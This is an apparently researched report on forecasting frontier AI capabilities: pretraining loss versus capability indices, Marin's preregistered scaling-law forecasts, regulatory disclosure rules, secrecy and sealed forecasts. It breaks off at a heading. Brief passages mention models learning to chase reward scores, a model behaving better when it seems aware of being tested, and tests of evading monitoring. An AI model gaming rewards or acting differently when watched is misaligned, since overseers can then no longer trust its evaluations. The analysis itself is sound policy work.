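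Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own index, the AECI. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because few models have been tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks. The scores can still be close, with o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 in Epoch AI's ECI table, and at 142.5 and 149 in Anthropic's index.

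### The same loss, but very different scores

On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, from Claude 1 to unreleased models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called Pachocki's essay a valuable contribution and described loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but disagreed with Pachocki about using it as the basis for a limit.

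Much of Kaplan's evidence came from OpenAI's figures. The table shows these next to some of Anthropic's, as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies measured loss on different data and in different units, so loss is comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
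| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. A forecaster extrapolating from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 alone would have predicted a gain of less than one point, because a drop of 0.028 in loss between those two models came with a gain of 10 points. A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

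*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. An upper bound would be more useful for safety, since a regulator or a cautious developer mostly wants to know how capable a model might turn out to be.

thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from post-training. A forecast based on loss alone would have predicted almost no improvement over that period.

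One weakness of the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is that OpenAI had used extensive reinforcement learning to make o3 a reasoning model but had not done this with GPT-4.5. The scores show what each finished model could do, whereas Pachocki is interested in what a developer could get out of the pretrained model. With the same reinforcement learning as o3, GPT-4.5 might well have scored higher, and a limit on loss would then have stopped the right model. Nobody has published that experiment. Pachocki concedes that the measure misses gains from reasoning.

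Kaplan's data also give some support to Pachocki's view. Seven Claude models since June 2026, including three unreleased ones, have both a reported loss and an AECI score. A straight line fitted to those seven models comes within 3 points of every score, and the scores span 16 points. Anthropic was also improving its post-training during those months, so the lower loss may not have caused the higher scores. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, the line gives a score of about 155, far above the 130 to 140.5 that the three Sonnet models reached. A line that closely fits half a year of models can therefore be badly wrong for models from a year or two earlier.

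According to 机器之心, METR found a similar instability in a November 24 analysis. Since the start of 2026, OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times as fast as before, but the ECI had not sped up nearly as much. Pachocki, by contrast, expects each small reduction in loss to bring a larger leap in intelligence as loss approaches its floor. Both claims could be true if the floor is still far away, but nobody knows where it is.

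How much of the reducible loss an improvement removes depends on the irreducible loss, the floor that no model can go below. If the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code is 0.6, the step from 0.761 to 0.732 removed 18 percent of the reducible loss. If it is 0.3, the same step removed 6 percent.

### Whether companies could compare their losses

A common limit requires a measure that works the same way for every company, but loss per token depends on how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 275, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.91. The second model looks better only because its tokens are shorter.

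This problem could affect even OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for the change. If the new tokens are longer on average, the curve understates the improvement between the two models. Measuring loss per byte, as Bhagia and colleagues did, removes this problem. Microsoft could report a loss on OpenAI's scale without converting to loss per byte, since it uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test set.

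The choice of test data is harder to settle. OpenAI's test consists of its own code, and Pachocki admits that this would be a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had learned from other kinds of text. A model trained on a lot of similar code would get a lower loss without being more capable in general. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it. A public test set would let anyone check the figures, but companies would then have to keep it out of their training data. Keeping the test set secret would avoid that problem only if every developer trusted whoever held it.

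These objections matter much less for a forecast inside one company than for a numerical limit that different companies must all stay below. A developer that keeps the tokenizer and test set fixed can predict its next model's loss and compare the prediction with the result, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

Kaplan adds that a limit would give companies a reason to make their losses look worse. They wouldn't have to falsify anything. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include:

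- **Changing the end of the run.** The loss normally falls as the learning rate declines, so a different schedule can leave it higher.
- **Changing the objective.** A developer could add other training goals, or use a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train the model simply to predict the next token.
- **Letting the test format drift.** If the test text is laid out differently from the training text, the model predicts it less well.

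In each case, reinforcement learning could still bring the model to the same final ability. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. Kaplan argues that to lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors could more easily detect.

The contrast is real but somewhat overstated, because a developer can also lower an index score by giving the model less time to think or worse tools during the test, while customers and staff use better settings. Anthropic's own comparison shows how much test settings can differ, since it tested Claude in the best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. An index would need fixed rules for elicitation, just as loss would need fixed rules for the learning rate and the test text.

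### What a limit on pretraining would encourage

Kaplan also worries that developers would respond to a limit on pretraining by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. They could train a smaller base model and then do much more reinforcement learning on it, or move some ordinary next-token training into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks and scoring rules. A single badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what people want, and harder optimisation makes the problem worse.

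Kaplan compares four recent models that went through post-training together, as evidence that better pretraining may produce safer models. On an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the most capable, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan rightly treats this evidence as preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may partly explain its better behaviour. Four models are also too few to separate the effect of pretraining from that of their other differences.

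Pachocki's side makes a serious argument that the more a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, the less its developer can learn from reading what it writes. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models that watch for misbehaviour can improve along with the models they monitor. Neither essay's figures show whether they improve fast enough.

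Any pause that covers only pretraining also has a problem. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) summarises Kaplan's point that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train, and might then move ahead in one large step when it was lifted.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of measurement: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would check the results. These additions would cover what loss misses in models like o3, but the index lacks the advantage that Pachocki saw in loss. Unless a developer can predict the index score in advance, it can get the score only after training the model whose abilities it wants to limit.

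### Is an index easier to predict than a benchmark?

An index helps a forecaster because unusual results on individual tests partly cancel out and the score can keep rising after older tests saturate. In the backtests by Pimpale and colleagues, forecasts that used a general ability score as an intermediate step had slightly smaller errors than those that used a chess-style rating. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has also risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

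But the straight line began with a speed-up that the earlier trend had not predicted. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so a forecast that extended the old trend for two years would have been about 14 points too low. Epoch AI also compared candidate curves by how well they predicted unseen data. Three of four measures of progress showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models.

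It happened again on a smaller scale in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic seems to have made at least half a year's normal progress on the index in two months. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR later found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. An index removes much of the noise of single benchmarks, but forecasters can't use it to foresee that developers are about to find a better method.

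The index also becomes less precise at the top of its range. With the steepness of 0.1 used above, a rise from 50 to 51 percent on a benchmark adds 0.4 points to the estimate of a model's ability, while a rise from 98 to 99 percent adds 7. A few disputed questions in an easy test could therefore noticeably change a very strong model's score, unless the index contains enough harder tests to outweigh the easy one.

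A good forecast of the index can still be a poor forecast of a particular ability. If the index forecast is 5 points too low, the implied score on a benchmark in the middle of its range is off by about 12 percentage points. Two models with the same index can also have very different abilities. One may be better at mathematics and the other at breaking into computer networks, which may be the only ability that matters for safety.

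As with METR's time horizons, a registered forecast of the index must specify the version. Epoch AI once described typical frontier progress as about 0.6 units a year, on a scale it has since replaced. On November 4, 2026, it switched the ECI to a Bayesian model, which it says gives better-justified uncertainty ranges.

Forecasts of loss and of post-training can fail for different reasons, so a developer would learn more by registering two forecasts than one. Before pretraining, it could forecast the loss. Once it knew the loss, but before post-training, it could forecast an index score and some individual benchmark scores, given a stated amount of reinforcement learning and a stated thinking budget. If OpenAI had done this for o3, a correct loss forecast and a 20-point miss on the index would have shown that pretraining had gone to plan and that the post-training forecast had failed. The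 second forecast would come too late to inform the decision to pretrain the model, so the developer would still need an earlier and much wider forecast range to make that decision.

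## 2026: Marin preregisters its runs in public

In 2026, Marin published loss forecasts for two of its largest training runs and then compared them with the results. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released late that year mostly describe models they had already trained. Marin is a much smaller project that describes itself as an open lab for building foundation models, the general-purpose models that other developers adapt to particular uses. It publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works, and anyone can join. Google supports it through a programme that gives researchers access to its AI chips.

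### Where Marin records a prediction

Marin keeps its plans on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss it in threads called issues. Marin's guidelines require contributors to open an issue for every experiment. In it, they must describe what they will change, how large the models will be, how much text the models will train on and which metrics will decide the outcome. They must also state a hypothesis or goal, which the guidelines define as a prediction made in advance that "serves as a preregistration". They then submit the code for review, along with the result of a tiny test run and an estimate of the full cost. If the reviewers approve, Marin runs the experiment and adds the results to the same issue.

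Each issue also links to the public training logs, so a reader can compare the date of the forecast with the first log entries, which show when the run began. Outside companies host both records, so Marin would find it hard to backdate either. However, contributors can edit an issue later, and the guidelines ask them to add a summary of the current status to its description, so a reader may need GitHub's edit history to find the original wording.

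The table compares the guidelines with what a registered prediction should specify.

| | What Marin's guidelines ask for |
|---|---|
| Model and recipe | The planned changes, the model size, the amount of training and the full code |
| Measure and test set | The metrics |
| Elicitation | Nothing specific |
| Predicted value and range | A hypothesis or goal, with no number or range required |
| Date | Nothing, but GitHub adds it automatically |
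| Rule for changes to the run | Comments on bug fixes and new analyses, but no rule for whether the prediction still counts |

An issue can satisfy the guidelines and still be too vague to score. The guidelines' own example of a prediction, "optimizer A will be faster", would be true even if the difference were tiny. A goal isn't really a prediction, since a team can aim for a result it doesn't expect to reach. For its largest runs, though, Marin has predicted a number.

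Marin also publishes disappointing results. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* includes several attempts to improve a model with reformatted web pages, all with conclusions like "no major improvement". But contributors curate this list by hand, and it has gaps. For example, it gives no conclusion for an early project to predict the performance of Marin's models with scaling laws.

### One recipe for every size

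Marin's earlier models would have been very hard to forecast. For its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin followed what it calls the "Tootsie Roll" playbook, which means starting to train, measuring a lot and changing the run in response to the results. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the run began on chips that Google could take back for other users. It moved to older chips when the first ones became scarce, and the loss began to spike persistently at around step 70,000. Improvising was a sensible way to train a good model on an uncertain supply of hardware, but nobody could have scored a forecast for the original plan, because Marin didn't follow it to the end.

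For Delphi, a family of models it released in 2026, Marin settled the recipe first. Will Held and the Marin Community describe the project in a blog post called *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. One of the model cards, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, lists three parts:

- a recipe that turns any compute budget into a full set of training settings
- a suite of models trained with that recipe, on budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs
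- a scaling law that uses the smaller models to predict the larger ones.

As DeepMind had done for Chinchilla, Marin varied the model size at several fixed levels of compute, so some of the small models deliberately have a poor ratio of tokens to parameters. The one on the card has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. The model Marin wanted to predict has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, according to FriendliAI's copy of its card. That is 25 tokens per parameter, fairly close to Hoffmann's rule of thumb of 20.

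Marin preregistered a forecast of this model's final loss, and it was within 0.2 percent of the result. The card gives the error only as a percentage, but Marin has released the data behind every chart in the blog post, and each row links to the run's log. Anyone can therefore look up the losses and refit the curve, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-4.

According to the card, the forecast used "300× less compute than the training run itself". This is best read as the ratio of the largest run's compute to that of the largest small run used to predict it. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) reanalyses the records of 88 Delphi runs, of which 81 were small runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and seven were larger runs of between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOPs. The ratio between the two maximums is about 330. The figure can't refer to the forecast's total compute, because just two runs at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs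 would use 1/167 of the largest run's compute, already more than 1/300, and finding the best model size at that level takes several runs. Marin also did 3,737 runs to explore the optimiser's settings.

Marin extrapolated by a factor of 330, far less than Meta's 3,800 for Llama 3 or OpenAI's 10,000 for GPT-4. But Marin preregistered its forecast and stated the error, which neither Meta nor OpenAI did, so its result is better evidence that a developer can predict loss in advance.

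It is still only one forecast, and luck probably helped. Marin trained some of the larger Delphi models more than once with different random seeds, so readers can check how much luck helped. Marin calls only the forecast for the largest run "pre-registered", so the other large runs don't add to its record of registered forecasts.

### Why the learning rate matters to the forecast

A model learns too slowly if its learning rate (the size of each update) is too low, and training can become unstable if the rate is too high. The best rate changes with the size of the model and the length of the run. Repeating the largest run to find it would be too expensive, so a developer has to use a rule to estimate it from small models.

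The forecast depends on that rule as much as on the scaling law. A law fitted to well-tuned small models predicts the loss of a well-tuned large one. If the rule gives the large model a poor rate, the loss will be above the forecast even though the law was correct. The rule can also distort the fit itself. If it already works less well for the largest of the small models, their losses will be a little too high, the curve will seem to flatten too soon, and the fitted irreducible loss will be too high.

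Delphi's rule lowers the learning rate for longer runs by multiplying it by

(T₀/T)^0.3

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. Other parts of the rule deal with things like model size. For the small run with 7 billion tokens this factor is 0.74, and for the largest run it is 0.19. Suppose the correct exponent were 0.25 instead of 0.3. The rate would then be only 5 percent too low in the small run, which Marin might never notice, but 24 percent too low in the large one.

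Errors of this kind do occur. Developers commonly assume that the best learning rate, plotted against scale on logarithmic axes, follows a straight line. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that it can curve upwards at larger scales, in which case a developer who extends a straight line from small runs will choose too low a rate.

Delphi's optimiser may reduce this problem. With the usual optimiser, AdamW, the overall size of a model's weights can change during training, so the same learning rate can produce a larger relative change at one point than at another. Marin used AdamH, one of the methods tested in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026). AdamH keeps each of the model's main weight matrices at its initial size, so the learning rate directly controls the relative change. It also makes weight decay unnecessary, so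 there is one fewer setting to tune.

*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* reports that the best learning rates for AdamH followed an almost perfectly straight line in its tests. The researchers fitted the line to runs of 20 to 40 billion tokens and extended it to 100 billion. When they used little compute on the small runs, the learning rate chosen this way wasted much less compute with AdamH than with AdamW. But the model in that test had only 64 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a model with 25 billion.

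Marin's exploratory runs indicate how much the settings matter. They vary seven optimiser settings across 24 combinations of model width, batch size and training length. Li and Liu hid the results for one combination at a time and used the rest to choose settings for it, comparing two programs that learn to predict a number from a table of examples. On average, the settings chosen by TabPFN gave a loss 0.0038 above the best one measured, and those chosen by XGBoost gave a loss 0.0254 above it. Marin's reported miss was 0.2 percent on a loss of 2.25, or 0.0045, so choosing the settings by a mediocre method could cause a miss several times as large.

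The learning rate schedule also matters. In every Delphi run, the rate rises over the first 10 percent of training, stays constant, and then falls to zero over the last 20 percent. Each small model therefore completes a shorter version of the large model's schedule, whereas Kaplan's 2020 study used partial runs.

Before settling on this recipe, Marin had tested muP, a well-known rule for carrying settings over from small models to large ones, and listed it as "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". Delphi's rule comes from the same line of research. Marin had also favoured a different schedule in an earlier comparison, where it judged the type that Delphi uses only as not "terrible".

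### Forecasts for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K

Marin also used Delphi to forecast scores on three benchmarks with a two-step method. The soft metric is the log-probability of the answer options for MMLU, and the loss per byte of text for HumanEval and GSM8K, where the model has to write its own answer.

Marin could not use the small Delphi models to fit the S-shaped curve for the second step. According to Marin, scores on these tests stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, and every run in the loss fit was below that level. Marin therefore fitted the curve to models outside the Delphi family, much as Meta had used Llama 2. The curve could easily be wrong for Delphi on GSM8K, for instance, if the outside models had been trained on many more worked solutions to school mathematics problems.

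Marin's model cards don't report errors for the three benchmark forecasts or describe those forecasts as preregistered, so the loss forecast's success shouldn't be treated as evidence that the benchmark forecasts were accurate.

### A mixture-of-experts model beats its forecast

Marin's second large forecast was for a different kind of model, called a mixture-of-experts. Many of its parameters belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can store a lot of information in its experts without running all of them on every token, which would take more compute. Marin had earlier found that such a model did better than an ordinary one of similar size, although it used the hardware less efficiently.

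The new model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active for each token. Marin launched the run in about April 2026, with a budget of 10^23 FLOPs and a preregistered loss prediction of 2.252. If the usual rule of thumb holds for active parameters, that budget is enough to train on about a trillion tokens. Liang announced in May that the run had finished with a lower loss than predicted.

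How far the final loss falls below the forecast matters, because 2.25 would make the forecast almost exact, while 2.15 would mean that the scaling law had failed badly. A large gap could arise because Marin tuned the small models less well than the large one, or because it changed the recipe during the run. Readers can check the public logs for such a change.

Marin could not reuse Delphi's scaling law for this run, because a mixture-of-experts model has more dimensions to scale, such as the number of experts and how many of them handle each token. Li and Liu tested several methods on records from 1,036 of Marin's mixture-of-experts runs, hiding the larger models and predicting their final losses. DeepMind's formula, which includes only model size and training tokens, had an average error of 0.058. A formula that also accounts for the share of parameters in use had an error of 0.035, and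 TabPFN had an error of 0.019. The runs in these backtests had widely varying settings, so forecasting a single fixed recipe should be easier. Still, the results suggest that success with an ordinary model like Delphi doesn't guarantee success with a mixture-of-experts model.

### An outside forecast for Marin's largest run

Because Marin's logs are public, other researchers can use them to test their own methods. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, which takes many of its test runs from Marin, studies which run in a group a developer should continue after seeing the first fifth of each. In the pretraining groups, choosing runs by GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts achieved nearly the best final loss with at least a third less compute than continuing whichever runs were ahead.

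Li and Liu went further and forecast a run still in progress. In the summer of 2026, Marin was training a mixture-of-experts model with about 535 billion parameters, 23 billion active. On August 25, when the run was about 4 percent complete, Li and Liu froze a forecast of the rest of its loss curve. They gave TabPFN the records of four smaller models and the first five loss measurements from the large run. At the same time, they archived Marin's official scaling law, which used the same four small models but nothing from the large run.

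By September 24, the run was almost 15 percent complete and had produced 14 new measurements. The table shows the average errors so far.

| Forecast | Information from the large run | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | First five measurements | 0.022 |
| Marin's official scaling law | None | 0.058 |
| TabPFN | None | 0.079 |

TabPFN won only because it had data from the start of the run. Without that data, it did worse than Marin's simpler scaling law. The last two rows compare what a developer could predict with each method before paying for a run.

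All 14 measurements fell within TabPFN's 90 percent interval; Marin's law did not include one. But the measurements are successive points on one smooth curve, so they count as far fewer than 14 independent tests. Li and Liu disclose that they settled the scoring rules after the first two measurements arrived.

The error of 0.058 is about 13 times an error of 0.2 percent on a loss of 2.25. This early error seems to count against Marin's law, but the law could still predict the final loss accurately even if it misses the path there. At the pace of those first weeks, the run would finish in about May 2027, so nobody could score the forecast of the final loss in 2026.

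### How far Marin's models are from commercial ones

Delphi's largest run and the 129-billion-parameter model each used about 10^23 FLOPs. That is about 1/220 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and a thousandth of 10^26 FLOPs, which the largest runs had probably passed by 2025. To forecast a run of 10^26 FLOPs with Delphi's extrapolation factor, a developer would need small runs of up to 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, more than any Delphi run used. The developer could extrapolate further from smaller runs, but Marin's results don't show how much less accurate the forecast would be.

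Delphi's recipe also aims for the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Companies that serve millions of users often prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it is cheaper to run. Marin acknowledges that such a model may be better for heavy use. The smaller model's developer would need a prediction formula with separate terms for model size and training text, like the one Bhagia and colleagues used.

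Marin also has less to lose by publishing a forecast with all its small runs attached, because its purpose is to share its methods. Its experience therefore shows that public registration is practical for an open project, but not whether a company with secrets to protect would accept it.

The Delphi models have also had no post-training. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a follow-up web page with adjustable charts, moves in that direction by studying further training on mathematical text. It fits a scaling law to the final mathematics loss of models pretrained with up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, and compares its predictions with the results at 10^21 and 10^22. Readers can remove the largest models from the fit and see the predictions get worse. The demonstration is useful, but it is a backtest and fits a separate law for each learning rate and mix of training text.

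Reinforcement learning changed the largest Delphi model much more. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* trained it on hard competition problems, and its success rate on them rose from about 4 percent to about 29 percent in 160 steps. The gain is partly a matter of elicitation, since the model needed three worked examples in its prompt, and the training signal collapsed when its answers were allowed to vary as much as the standard recipe suggests. Success on training problems also tends to overstate success on new ones. Even so, nobody could have predicted a gain this large from Marin's loss forecast.

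## 2023 to 2026: could registration become a norm?

Marin's contributors register forecasts to follow the project's guidelines, and they have no trade secrets to protect. A commercial developer would need some other reason, such as a law or a gatekeeper whose approval it needs. Laws and company policies already require developers to disclose a good deal before or during training, but none of those in the table requires them to predict a model's performance and then have someone score the prediction.

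| Rule or policy | What the developer has to provide | Closest thing to a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOPs | The expected compute |
| Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (2025, voluntary) | A safety framework with risk tiers, and a report on each model | An estimate of when the company will reach the next risk tier |
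| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Much the same, with reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Regular risk reports | Informal expectations |
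| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards that depend on the results | Very little since the 2025 revision |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Repeated early-warning tests | A safety margin for progress between tests |

### Why these rules don't amount to registration

The only forecast in the notice under the AI Act is of training compute, which the developer controls. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate it before they start pretraining. If a company plans to use 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and does so, this shows that it can keep to a compute budget, but not whether it knew what the model would be able to do. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 had the same limit. It would have required quarterly reports from companies planning to start a run of more than 10^26 FLOPs within six months.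 METR responded with suggestions on security and on red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must predict when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they must explain their assumptions. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, so an official could later score the prediction, but the code doesn't require anyone to. The prediction also isn't tied to a particular training run. If a company expects to reach the next tier in cybersecurity by June 2027 and gets there in May with a model nobody had planned when the company made the prediction, the prediction was still good.

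Google DeepMind's safety margin relies on an implicit forecast. The company sets an alert level below the capability level it considers dangerous, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 80, the alert level is 65 and the company tests its models every three months (invented numbers). The company is predicting that no model will gain more than 15 points in three months. It could publish how often that prediction held without revealing anything about its models.

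Anthropic's policy of October 2024 asked staff for informal forecasts of whether further training would raise a model's test results before the next round of testing. The company has since moved to regular risk reports, which describe the models it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A forecast that the next model will cross a threshold can't be scored if experts with access to internal data can't settle whether a finished model has crossed it.

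In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has also begun to publish figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These figures describe the present, but forecasters could predict future values if Anthropic published them regularly.

A risk assessment written before training comes closer to registration, because the assessors have no model to test and must make assumptions about its abilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined US legislation that includes mandatory risk assessment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies would have to assess advanced models before training them or using them internally. Regulators could also block the training of models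 above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards were inadequate, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

A regulator can't apply a capability threshold to a training run that hasn't started unless somebody predicts what the model will be able to do. The proposal therefore depends on forecasts, but neither summary of it mentions scoring them. A developer could write that it expects "moderately better" cybersecurity skills, which would count as an assessment but would be hard to prove wrong. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a numerical forecast with a range and a later comparison with the result.

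### Secrecy

Anthropic already makes forecasts of the sort that a registry would need, and in 2026 it showed some to outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. The data included "forecasts of a future model's metrics", according to a passage of the report that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how efficient the company's training had become, and it interviewed about 15 members of staff. Its main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but METR was unsure of this and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

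METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and the agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that the redacted information is commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is harder to dismiss, because even people who don't care about Anthropic's profits might accept it. A detailed loss forecast could do similar harm. If a company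 published its small runs and the curve fitted to them, rivals could see how efficient its recipe was and perhaps work out which changes had helped.

Publishing a forecast's score reveals far less than publishing the forecast itself. An outside assessor could report that the loss was within 0.4 percent of the prediction and that six of eight benchmark scores fell inside their 80 percent ranges, without disclosing the loss, the training recipe or the names of the benchmarks. METR could do this for the forecasts it saw if it can keep a dated copy and see the finished model's results. The agreement would have to exempt the score from redaction, because otherwise the company could remove it whenever the forecast was inaccurate.

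Other companies have chosen to publish some of these numbers. According to thezvi, when Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Microsoft then reported a loss of 0.819 on the same test for its MAI-2 Base model, and described the result as roughly comparable to that of the pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

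The disclosures show that companies can share losses without obvious damage, but they are weaker evidence about forecasts for runs that haven't finished. The published figures describe models that already exist, whereas a forecast reveals what a company expects to have in several months, while its rivals still have time to respond. Nathan Calvin, a commentator quoted by thezvi, argued that OpenAI's decision proves such figures can't be very sensitive commercially, but that goes too far because publishing may help a company with good results and still hurt one that is behind.

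Securities law is a related worry because Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. thezvi thought the company might have to wait until the quiet period after the listing ended on December 14, and that investors could sue over a figure its prospectus had left out. But Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. Investors who bought shares because of a forecast may also feel misled if the model disappoints. US law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but not for statements made in an initial public offering.

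### Sealing a forecast

A developer that won't publish a forecast before a run can still commit to it in advance, using a method called commit and reveal. It writes down the forecast, for example "Run A, final loss on test set T: 2.250, 80 percent range 2.24 to 2.26", and adds a long random code. It then puts the whole text through a hash function such as SHA-256, a public procedure that turns any text into a fingerprint of 64 characters, and publishes the fingerprint before the run starts. After the run, it publishes the forecast and the code, and anyone can repeat the procedure to check whether the fingerprints match. Changing 2.250 to 2.251 would produce a completely different fingerprint.

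Without the random code, a competitor who knew the usual wording could compute the fingerprint for every plausible loss in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

Under this procedure, a developer can seal any number of forecasts. Suppose it knows only that the loss will fall between 2.15 and 2.35. It can seal 20 forecasts, at 2.155, 2.165 and so on up to 2.345. Wherever the result falls in that range, one of the 20 will be within 0.005 of it, an error of about 0.2 percent. Marin reported the same accuracy for its largest Delphi run, but this developer would have achieved it without any skill. If the forecast is a list of ten yes-or-no predictions, sealing all 1,024 possible lists, which a laptop could produce almost instantly, guarantees that one is entirely correct.

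A registry can prevent this with a few rules. It would accept one sealed forecast per measure for each run, under the company's own name, ignore fingerprints published anywhere else, and count any forecast the developer never opened as a miss. Staff could apply these rules without reading any forecasts, so the registry could be cheap to run. But they couldn't tell whether a sealed forecast was too vague to score until the developer opened it.

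With escrow, a trusted third party holds the text itself. The escrow agent can reject a vague forecast at once, and can open the forecast on the agreed date even if the developer no longer wants it opened. But because the agent sees only the documents it receives, it can't tell whether the run had already begun when the forecast arrived, or whether the developer reports the true final loss.

An auditor can check both by reading the training logs and either running the final test or watching the company run it. But the company has to let an outsider see much more. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators with continuing access to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments. The evaluators could publish their findings, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. People with that access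 could audit forecasts with little extra work.

In practice, companies show evaluators less than an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data during METR's assessment. Auditors may also hesitate to embarrass a company that can end their access. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Boston 25 News's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Escrow avoids most of this dependence, since the agent needs nothing from the developer after the deposit. A sensible arrangement might use a public registry for the dates and the number of forecasts, and an auditor only for the results.

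### How a developer could game its forecasts

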